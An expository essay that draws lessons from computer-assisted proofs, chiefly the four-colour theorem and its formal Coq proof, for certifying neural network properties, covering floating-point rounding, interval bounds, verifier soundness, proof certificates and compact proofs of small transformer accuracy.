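# Lessons from computer-assisted mathematical proofs for certifying neural network properties

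## Rounding, case checking and what a neural network verifier claims

A computer-assisted proof is a mathematical proof in which some steps are computations too long to check by hand. The first famous one settled the four-colour problem in 1976, and mathematicians have since proved theorems about sphere packing, chaotic motion and combinatorics in the same way. Engineers now want such proofs about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from written instructions. Software that searches for these proofs is called a neural network verifier.

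A reader can doubt a computer-assisted proof because of rounding or because of the number of cases it checks. Computers usually keep a fixed number of digits, so a quantity computed as 0.4999 may really be 0.5001, and a proof that needs it to stay below one half then fails. A proof may also reduce a theorem to thousands of yes-or-no questions. Even if these involve no rounding, a reader may wonder whether the list is complete and whether the program that worked through it had a bug. Computing with more digits would not fix a missing case. Neural network verifiers face both rounding and case-checking problems because they add rounded numbers and split their work into cases.

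### Floating-point numbers and intervals

Nearly all numerical software, neural networks included, uses floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number has the form s · 2^e, where s holds the digits and e sets the position of the binary point. Double precision, the common 64-bit format, uses 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. When the exact result of an operation does not fit the format, the processor rounds it, by default to the nearest number that does.

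Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but the next number it can represent is 2^53 + 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show the effect of this gap in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the first sum falls midway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 2^53. Reordering it as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2^24, about 17 million. Smaller losses of this sort can occur whenever a program adds numbers of different sizes, which is most of what a neural network does.

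Interval arithmetic is the standard defence against rounding error. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], their difference is [a − d, b − c], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. To allow for rounding, the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. In the troublesome sum, 2^53 + 1 becomes [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2]. This interval is wide, but it contains the true value, 1, and a proof that only needs the result to be below 3 can use it.

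Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide even when there is no rounding error. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0, but the rule for differences gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. In a long calculation, the excess width can build up until the final bounds are still correct but too wide to prove anything of interest.

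### Networks and their properties

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes each layer by the formula V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i). The layer multiplies the list of values from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training fixes the weights and biases, so the trained network is a large but ordinary mathematical function.

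A ReLU is active when its input is positive, passing the input on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, outputting 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods handle easily. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried their method on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 has 91 digits. Their method avoids checking most combinations in practice because many ReLUs turn out not to matter for a given question, but they also proved the general problem NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

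*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the general form of the properties people want to prove: for all x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. Here f is the network, P picks out a set of inputs, and Q is a condition on the output. The exact statement of P and Q is the specification. For the collision-avoidance system, P might describe an intruder straight ahead and closing, and Q might require that the network not advise "clear of conflict".

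The property that researchers study most is local robustness. An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. It is locally robust at an image x₀, with radius ε, if every image within distance ε of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. Under the usual measure of distance, this means that altering each pixel by at most ε cannot change the label. A robustness theorem covers only the surroundings of one particular image, so each new image needs its own theorem. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute this to the lack, in most cases, of a precise definition of the inputs that a network will receive in use, which leads people to approximate those inputs by small regions around the images in a dataset.

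A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Neither quality is enough alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. A proof needs soundness above all, and verifiers that are complete in theory lose some completeness in practice because they run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for a classifier of small colour photographs that was trained to be robust. It labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, proved that 66.04% of the images keep their correct label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. It had no answer for 6.58% of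 the images after 1,000 seconds.

Soundness also depends on which network the theorem describes. Verifiers typically reason about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard (2020) warn in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate the guarantee.

### A true claim that intervals cannot prove

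A sound method can fail to prove something obvious even about a network with only two ReLUs. Suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1], the hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is y = a + b. The claim to prove is that y stays below 1.5. This is true because at most one of the two ReLUs is above zero for any x, so y = |x|, which never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic proceeds one step at a time:

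- x lies in [−1, 1], so a lies in [0, 1];
- −x lies in [−1, 1], so b lies in [0, 1];
- y = a + b therefore lies in [0, 2].

Since 2 is not below 1.5, a verifier that uses only intervals has to return "unknown". The interval is too wide because the calculation ignores that a and b come from the same x. The output could reach 2 only if a and b were both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. This is the dependency problem again. Rounding plays no part, because double precision represents −1, 0, 1 and 2 exactly, and calculating with a thousand digits would give the same interval. Treating positive and negative x separately would remove the dependency problem, but it would require checking two cases instead of one.

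The weights determine whether the lost connection does any harm. With a minus sign instead of a plus in y = a + b, the network returns x, and intervals give its exact output range, [−1, 1]. Katz and colleagues use this network as a toy example to explain their method.

Larger networks can contain many copies of the harmful version. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built such networks on purpose in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They arranged ReLUs in pairs that receive w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂, and chose the constants so that either ReLU can switch off but never both at once. The network's robustness depends on this. Troxell and colleagues point out that most verifiers that work with approximate bounds start by treating the ReLUs as independent, and recover the connections only through computationally intensive refinement.

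### Finding a counterexample and showing there is none

If we feed a million random values of x into the two-ReLU network and y never exceeds 1, we have decent evidence but not a proof. There are about 9 × 10^18 double-precision values of x between −1 and 1, and a network that takes images has thousands of inputs instead of one. Researchers use much cleverer searches than random sampling, but a search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is still complete and unsound, in the terms above. It accepts every true property, along with any false one whose counterexamples it misses.

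A counterexample is easier to check than a report that none exists. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.9, the input x = 0.95 would have refuted it, and a sceptic could confirm this by running the network once. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the same imbalance in the general-purpose logic solvers on which many security analyses depend. A solver that finds a solution can give it to the user, but a solver that reports there is none leaves the user nothing to inspect.

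The verification competition's rules reflect this imbalance. The organisers do not generally know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has the burden of proof and must supply the input so that the organisers can run the network on it. They award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

Rounding complicates even the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be correct under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly inside the specified set and ran every network in one fixed software version. A counterexample whose output meets the conditions only to within 10^−4 still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's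 proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and concede that the status of inputs very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the computation.

On the main set of problems, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported. The counts range from 1, for α,β-CROWN among others, to 955, for an early prototype. These counts are a poor measure of false proofs. α,β-CROWN alone returned 1,982 verdicts that no counterexample exists, and an error in any of them would come to light only if another tool found a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing networks whose robustness they could prove on paper, and they found several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. Their method is a good way to find bugs, but it can't confirm a particular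 verdict on a trained network. Confirming one requires the verifier to output evidence with its answer, which the competition's organisers name as a longer-term goal.

### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

Evidence of this sort is called a certificate. It is data that a program outputs with its answer so that another program, the checker, can confirm the answer without repeating the search. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) explains the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It is easy to see that 6 divides both, but the answer also implies that no larger common divisor exists. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm provides evidence for this by also outputting two integers, here −1 and 3, for which (−1) · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6. Any number that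 divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. This argument holds however the program found the two integers.

Users then need to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the program that did the searching. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the description and code of one procedure for pairing up the points of a network fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. Kurt Mehlhorn, who co-wrote the paper, used to answer questions about the checkers by saying that programs so simple could be assumed correct. When the team tried to prove the one-page checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were connected in the network. Errors like this are a reason for interest in verified checkers, which come with a formal proof, checkable line by line by a computer, that they accept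 only correct certificates.

Even a verified checker has a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a checked result to be true. It tends to be larger than people expect. For a set of verified checkers written by AI agents, Philipp's list includes the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL (the small core that accepts or rejects each step of a proof), the tool that turns the proved definitions into runnable code, the compilers, the programs that read the input files, the routines that print the verdict, and the people who reviewed the specifications. The printing routines matter because an error there can misreport the verdict. In one experiment, a checker deliberately altered by swapping two exit commands passed verification and then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

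A proof checker cannot confirm that a specification states the intended property. Local robustness for an image classifier can be written in one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues found that it took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for neural network verification problems. At the time, VNN-LIB had no formal definition of what its statements meant. If one of those lines is wrong, the proof can still be valid, but it proves a different theorem from the one readers have in mind.

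## The four-colour theorem: a proof with too many cases to read

The proof of the four-colour theorem involves no rounding, so it shows the problem of case checking on its own. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a stretch of border get different colours, provided each country is a single connected piece. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

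Their proof supposes that the theorem is false and considers a minimal counterexample, which is a map with the fewest countries for which four colours are not enough. Four colours then suffice for every smaller map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of configurations, which are small clusters of neighbouring countries, and showed two things about it:

- Every minimal counterexample contains at least one configuration on the list. Such a list is unavoidable.
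- No minimal counterexample contains any configuration on the list. Such configurations are reducible.

Together, these statements rule out a minimal counterexample, so the theorem follows. Reducibility requires a separate check of each configuration, whereas unavoidability requires a proof that the list leaves nothing out. Checking every listed configuration is therefore not enough, because a counterexample might contain none of them. A neural network verifier that splits its problem into cases must likewise check each case and establish that the cases cover the whole problem.

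### Checking one configuration

To show that a configuration is reducible, we suppose that a minimal counterexample contains it, then remove the configuration from the map. The remaining map is smaller, so it can be coloured with four colours. If we can always extend such a colouring to the missing countries, perhaps after recolouring some of the others, then four colours are enough for the original map, so it was not a counterexample.

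The recolouring method comes from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof of the theorem in 1879. It takes two colours, say red and green, and a connected group of red and green countries that borders no other red or green country. Swapping the two colours throughout the group gives another valid colouring.

Kempe's list had only four configurations: a single country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Kempe correctly showed that the list is unavoidable. Two or three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country itself, and with four neighbours a swap can free a colour if necessary. For five neighbours Kempe used two swaps, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that two such swaps do not always work together, as Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. The first swap can change the group of countries on which the second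 depends.

Kempe's incorrect proof was short enough for anyone to read, yet it was accepted for eleven years. Its main list of cases was complete, but the check of one case failed. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, traces the failure to missing cases in Kempe's enumeration of the ways two-coloured groups can connect the five neighbours. A proof can therefore miss cases inside a single case check as well as in its main list.

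Later mathematicians replaced the five-neighbour country with larger clusters. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four countries, each with five neighbours, is reducible. A ring of six countries surrounds the diamond and can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after suitable colour swaps. The number of colourings to check grows quickly with the size of the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14 countries.

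Even an expert could get one of these checks wrong. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the theorem would follow if one configuration with a ring of 14 were reducible by swaps alone. Heinrich Heesch, who had worked on the problem since the 1930s, recognised it from a list of configurations already found to be reducible in that way. Shimamoto asked for a second check. The computer run took 26 hours and showed that the configuration was not reducible by swaps alone, so the proof failed.

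### Why no case is missing

Nobody can inspect every possible map, so proving unavoidability requires a general argument. Heesch devised one, called discharging, that works like bookkeeping. It applies to maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, and proving the theorem for these maps proves it for all maps.

Suppose each country with k neighbours has a charge of 6 − k. A country with five neighbours has charge 1, a country with six has 0, and a country with seven has −1. Let the map have N corners, E borders and F countries, counting the outside as a country. By Euler's formula, N + F − E = 2. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Combining the equations gives 2E = 6F − 12. Adding up the number of neighbours over all countries counts each border twice, so the total charge of every such map, however large, is 6F − 2E = 12.

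Wilson illustrates the method with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904. Suppose every country has at least five neighbours, as in any minimal counterexample. Call a country with five neighbours a pentagon and one with six a hexagon. Wernicke showed that at least one pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon.

Suppose this never happens. Then every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven neighbours. Let each pentagon give one fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours. The pentagons end with 0, and the hexagons stay at 0. A country with k ≥ 7 neighbours starts with 6 − k. Pentagons never touch each other, so at most half of the country's neighbours are pentagons, and it receives at most k/10. It ends with at most 6 − 0.9k, which is negative for every k ≥ 7. No country now has a positive charge, but moving charge around cannot change the total of 12. This contradiction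 proves the claim.

The calculation covers infinitely many maps without listing any of them. But Wernicke's two configurations were not known to be reducible, so the four-colour theorem needed a longer list and more complicated rules for moving charge. Some countries may still end with a positive charge under these rules. The prover has to check every arrangement of neighbours that allows this and find a listed configuration in each.

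### The proof of 1976

Appel and Haken used a computer to test reducibility but did the final discharging by hand. Late in 1975 they had decided to let charge jump over hexagons, and rewriting their discharging program to allow this would have been a lot of work. The final discharging procedure had 487 rules. By Wilson's account, they examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries by hand, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Their first list had 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication by removing repeats and configurations that contained others.

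Appel and Haken gave the computer at most 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 on a faster one, to prove a configuration reducible. If it ran out of time, they dropped the configuration and adjusted the discharging to use others. An unproved configuration was therefore more like a verifier's "unknown" than a counterexample, since it only meant they had to divide the cases differently.

Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. The remaining fifty took five days to repair. Haken saw this as evidence of "incredible stability", because a faulty configuration was easy to replace. The ease of repair is a good reason to expect the theorem to be true, but a weaker reason to think that the published proof had no gaps left, because it only concerns errors that somebody had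 found.

Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found another mistake, which took Haken two weeks to correct, and by the early 1980s rumours of a major flaw were spreading. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article and published a book in 1989 with all the known errors corrected. Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error apart from Schmidt's and a mistake in one drawing. But few people had tried to read the discharging argument in full, so other errors could have gone unnoticed.

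### Whether it counts as a proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct.
2. Nobody can survey the reducibility calculations.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they believe that the computer and its programs worked properly, which is a belief based on experience.
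4. So either the theorem has no proof, or mathematics now accepts a form of experiment as part of a proof.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* reproduces an analysis of their proof that lists the third premise as an assumption: "Technology and computer programming are sufficiently reliable."

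Paul Teller, another philosopher, rejected the first premise in 1980. He argued that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that surveyability is not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Swart (1980), who had worked on the four-colour problem, objected to the conclusion. He argued that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people arrive at them. But he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests he took doubts about long computations seriously.

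Swart also questioned whether hand proofs are any safer, since people get tired and lose concentration and computers do not. The error in Kempe's proof supports his doubt, as do the mistakes in the hand-checked part of Appel and Haken's. But a computer repeats a programmer's mistake on every run. Gonthier argues in *Formal Proof* that running the same code several times is weak evidence because it cannot reveal programmer error, the most common cause of wrong results.

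Teller's account fits what happened next better than Tymoczko's. Mathematicians reduced the doubt by improving the checks on the same kind of argument, without needing a looser standard of proof. Tymoczko was still right that accepting the result involves trusting a machine, and no later proof has entirely removed the need for that trust.

Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, also complained that the proof does not explain why the theorem is true. It shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, but Stewart called this answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence". His objection would stand even if everyone were certain that the proof was correct, and mathematicians raised it again in 2026 about long proofs found by AI. A readable version of the same argument is unlikely, because any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at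 least 12 countries, and a ring of 12 already has 22,144 colourings. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) presents a new proof of the same general kind that still relies on a computer to work out how much charge can pass between neighbours.

### The 1997 proof

*The Four-Colour Theorem*, by Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues (1994; journal version 1997), gives two reasons why doubts remained about Appel and Haken's proof. Part of the proof used a computer, and as far as the four mathematicians knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant for human readers. They found the unchecked hand work more disturbing. In 1993 they decided to settle the matter for themselves. They tried to read the original proof, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own, which has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules.

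They multiplied all charges by ten, so a country with d neighbours starts with 10(6 − d). They showed by hand that, unless a listed configuration appears nearby, countries with five or six neighbours end with exactly 0, and countries with 12 or more receive at most 5 units from each neighbour. A country with d ≥ 12 neighbours therefore ends with at most 10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d, which is never positive. That leaves countries with 7 to 11 neighbours.

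For each of these five numbers, the proof starts with a central country and assumes nothing about its surroundings. It then picks a nearby country and splits the problem into two cases, one where that country has at most c neighbours, for some number c, and one where it has at least c + 1. The splitting continues until each branch must contain a listed configuration, cannot leave the central country with a positive charge, or matches a branch already settled, up to symmetry. The two cases in each split cover all the possibilities, so a checker can confirm coverage one split at a time. A neural network verifier can split a ReLU into active and inactive cases in the same way.

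The resulting proof is about 13,000 lines long and is in effect a certificate that the cases cover every possibility. Robertson and colleagues wrote it in a form that a person could check in months and a computer in about 20 minutes. The reducibility checks took about three more hours on a workstation of the time.

They also accepted a longer list to make the argument simpler. With every reduction method they knew, they needed only 591 configurations. But one method was slow, and another replaced part of the map with something smaller, which required an intricate check by hand that the replacement did not make a country border itself. They called this "too dangerous and complicated" and kept only replacements that were easy to check. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) goes further, with 2,822 configurations that are all reducible by colour swaps alone. It avoids replacements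 but needs more computer time.

Robertson and colleagues published their programs and data. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the paper's referees, wrote separate programs in another language, ran them on two different processors and found no discrepancies. Another student wrote a third program for the unavoidability part. These checks guard against programming errors much better than rerunning the original code would, but separate programs can still share a mistake in the mathematics they implement.

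Readers of the 1997 proof therefore no longer had to trust the 10,000-neighbourhood hand check or rely on one team's programs. They still had to trust that at least one set of programs was correct and matched the mathematics in the paper. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* that for two lemmas the 1997 paper gave no proof, only a statement that they had verified them by computer. That paper also omitted the proof of a "folklore" theorem about how configurations fit into larger maps.

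The programs read the 633 configurations from a file, while human readers saw drawings in an appendix. If the two differed, the computer and the reader would be checking different lists. Robertson and colleagues noticed that they could make the file the official list and treat the drawings as illustrations. But one lemma required readers to inspect the drawings, so they had the programs check that lemma on the file as well.

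### Gonthier's formal proof

A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) in the files of John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that the four-colour proof needed more computing. It proposed a single run of a program and a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof-checking program could check that proof too.

Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research did essentially this with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. In 2000 he set out to prove part of the 1997 code correct. He succeeded, but this raised the question of whether the code's specification was right. He concluded that the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem, and finished doing so in 2005.

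For reducibility, Gonthier wrote a checking program in Coq's own language and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations. For a configuration with a ring of 14, a written-out argument would have to cover about 20 million cases. The formal proof has two steps, applying the correctness theorem and running the program, and the second took Coq an hour. The complete proof took three days to check, compared with about three hours for the 1997 programs.

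Reducibility, the part that had troubled the philosophers, was the easiest to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. The theory of planar maps took a few years, because facts that look obvious in a picture, such as that a map can be cut along a closed loop and glued back together, were hard to state and prove without the picture. The extra precision also helped with unavoidability. Gonthier proved that a simpler test is enough to establish that a configuration fits into a map, so the formal proof no longer depends on the folklore theorem.

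Gonthier says that with the formal proof, readers no longer have to trust human checks of the combinatorial arguments, or of whether specially written programs carry out their part of those arguments correctly. They still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq, and the compiler that built Coq. None of these is specific to the four-colour theorem, and people test them on many other tasks. Coq also stores the proofs its kernel accepts, so others can recheck them independently.

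People still have to read the definitions. Gonthier first proved a version about hypermaps, finite structures that encode how the corners, borders and countries of a map fit together. Its statement is short, but a sceptic would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of definitions and combinatorics to be sure that it meant the four-colour theorem. Gonthier therefore added a proof that starts from ordinary maps in the plane. Its statement depends on about 40 lines of basic topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. Nobody has to review the other 60,000 or so lines to know that the theorem is correct.

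## Proofs about small transformers: enumerating inputs or using the mechanism

The four-colour theorem covers infinitely many maps, but some networks have only finitely many possible inputs, so we can check every case by running the network on each one. There are usually far too many inputs for this. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used mechanistic interpretability to work out how some very small networks solve their task, then used that explanation to prove how often the networks are right.

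### The task and the theorem

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The network is a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It has one layer and 8,320 weights.

The network first turns each input number into a list of 32 values. An attention head then gives each of the four numbers a score, which depends on the number itself, on the last number in the sequence and slightly on position. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each input number contributes a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer, and the head averages these lists using the weights. The last number also adds a list of small values through a direct path around the head. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

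Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences. For each network, they sought to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. Unlike a local robustness theorem, this one covers the whole task. This is possible because the specification is exact. Every input has one correct answer, and we can write it down.

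Each proof combines a program that reads a network's weights and outputs b with a theorem that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gonthier divided the reducibility proof in the same way. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the theorem is short by comparison.

### Running every input

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy. For K = 4 there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences. Running the network on all of them takes a minute or so, according to Jason Gross in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025).

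A vocabulary of v numbers gives v^K sequences of length K. With v = 64, each extra position multiplies the count by 64, so K = 5 gives about 1.07 billion sequences and K = 20 gives 2^120, or about 1.3 × 10^36. Doubling the vocabulary at K = 4 multiplies the count by 16. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force at K = 20 would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

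Stopping the enumeration early also gives a valid but weak bound. Running the network on half of the inputs and finding them all correct proves only that accuracy is at least 50%. Proving a higher bound without running more inputs requires checks that each cover many inputs at once.

### Grouping inputs by their largest number

The trained networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.236, which multiplies its weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. A number that is 4 larger than another therefore gets about 140 times as much weight. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

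The first of the shorter proofs uses little of this explanation. In the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31, the largest number is 50, the last is 31, and the other two are fillers. A wrong answer's lead is the network's score for that answer minus its score for 50, so the lead is negative if the network scores 50 higher. Gross and colleagues proved that, for any wrong answer, changing the fillers to both 20 or both 7 gives a lead at least as high as the original in one of the two cases. So if the lead is negative on both 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, it is also negative on the original sequence. The program assumes the worst case for the small effect of position.

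It is therefore enough to check each combination of largest number, last number, filler and number of copies of the filler. For K = 4 there are 178,816 combinations, about one for every 94 sequences.

The bound loosens when the program turns these checks back into a count of sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 31, and 48 of the 50 possible fillers pass the check. The 50 can go in any of the three free places, with fillers in the other two, so the program counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences as correct out of 3 × 50² = 7,500. It counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right. The allowance for position also loosens the bound, because it combines the worst order of the numbers with the worst direct effect of position, and no real input may have both.

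This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations it takes grows with v³. It proves an average accuracy of 95.31%, about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. It takes roughly 2^25 operations instead of 2^47, partly because it multiplies the weight matrices together once and reuses the results. For K = 20, the same method proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

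### Shorter proofs with looser bounds

To get below v³, the program chooses a gap g and treats all fillers at least g below the largest number as one case, rather than checking each filler separately for every pair of largest and last numbers. It combines the most attention any of these fillers could draw with the most harmful contribution any of them could make, even if the two come from different fillers. This weakens the bound only slightly when the gap is wide, because much smaller numbers receive hardly any attention. But the program counts every sequence with a filler inside the gap as wrong, and for the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these make up about 6.9% of all sequences.

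Taking worst cases separately brings back the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of the network contributes k and another contributes −k, where k depends on a shared input number and lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by splitting one part into a remainder and an average that depends only on the shared number. They add the average to the other part before taking any minimum, so the two contributions in this example cancel exactly. Without this step, the average bound for their basic subcubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

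They tried 102 strategies on all 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. The table gives averages for K = 4, with operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Basic subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, approximating the attention scores and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
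| Subcubic, with cheaper bounds on the approximation errors | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The proofs in the last two rows save almost no computation at this size, but some of the computation they require grows more slowly as the network gets larger.

### Small errors that add up

The approximation in the last two rows uses a matrix of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number attended to. This matrix is the product of four others. Its rows are nearly identical, with scores that rise steadily with the size of the attended number, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can calculate the main patterns exactly with little compute, but it must also bound what remains.

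The remainder looks random and is small. In the closely examined network, two entries in the same row of the remainder differ by at most 1.85, while increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale. The hard part is proving that the remainder is small without multiplying out the matrices, which the approximation was meant to avoid.

The obvious method is to bound the size of each of the four factors and multiply the bounds. Using each factor's largest singular value, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, gives a limit of about 43 instead of 1.85. The Frobenius norm takes less computation but gives 2,732. At 7 per step, an error that large could cancel a difference of 390 between two input numbers. The inputs only go up to 63, so this limit is too loose to be useful in a proof. Gross and colleagues devised a method that lowers the limit to 97, or about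 14 steps. Its use accounts for most of the drop from 61.0% to 28.3% in the table.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. The small errors largely cancel in the actual network, but unless we know why, a proof has to allow for the case where they all reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation of why these errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the obstacle. Gross told Filan about projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. Another option is to estimate the noisy part by random sampling, which would give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

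### Rounding and machine checking

The theorem behind each bound is about exact real numbers, but the programs ran in floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues explain in an appendix that they leave two corrections to future work. One would bound how far the computed value can be from the exact one, and the other would bound how much accuracy can differ between the ideal network and the deployed one. Without them, 95.31% is not yet strictly a proved bound for either network. The corrections are probably small, since rounding can change the result of a check only when the margin is tiny. Brute force doesn't need them, because running the deployed network on every input measures its accuracy directly.

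No proof assistant checked any of this. Programs written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, compute the bounds, and the theorems stating that the bounds are valid are ordinary mathematics on paper. For the main subcubic theorem, the paper gives a one-line sketch that refers to earlier results. Gross, who helps to develop Coq, said the work could be done in a proof assistant. Currently, the work is closer to the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem than to Gonthier's, because the code is public but readers have to check for themselves that it matches the mathematics.

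### Other tasks and larger networks

The Max-of-K networks have no ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with ReLUs that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the ReLU layer, but had checked the layer's behaviour only by running the network on every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each ReLU contributes a rectangle under a curve, and for inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the total area is close to (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few fixed frequencies. This area is largest when c is the correct sum. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the rectangles' widths limit the error for all 59² = 3,481 inputs at once. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of weights in the layer. But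 the bound applies to the layer's output and does not measure how often the whole network is right.

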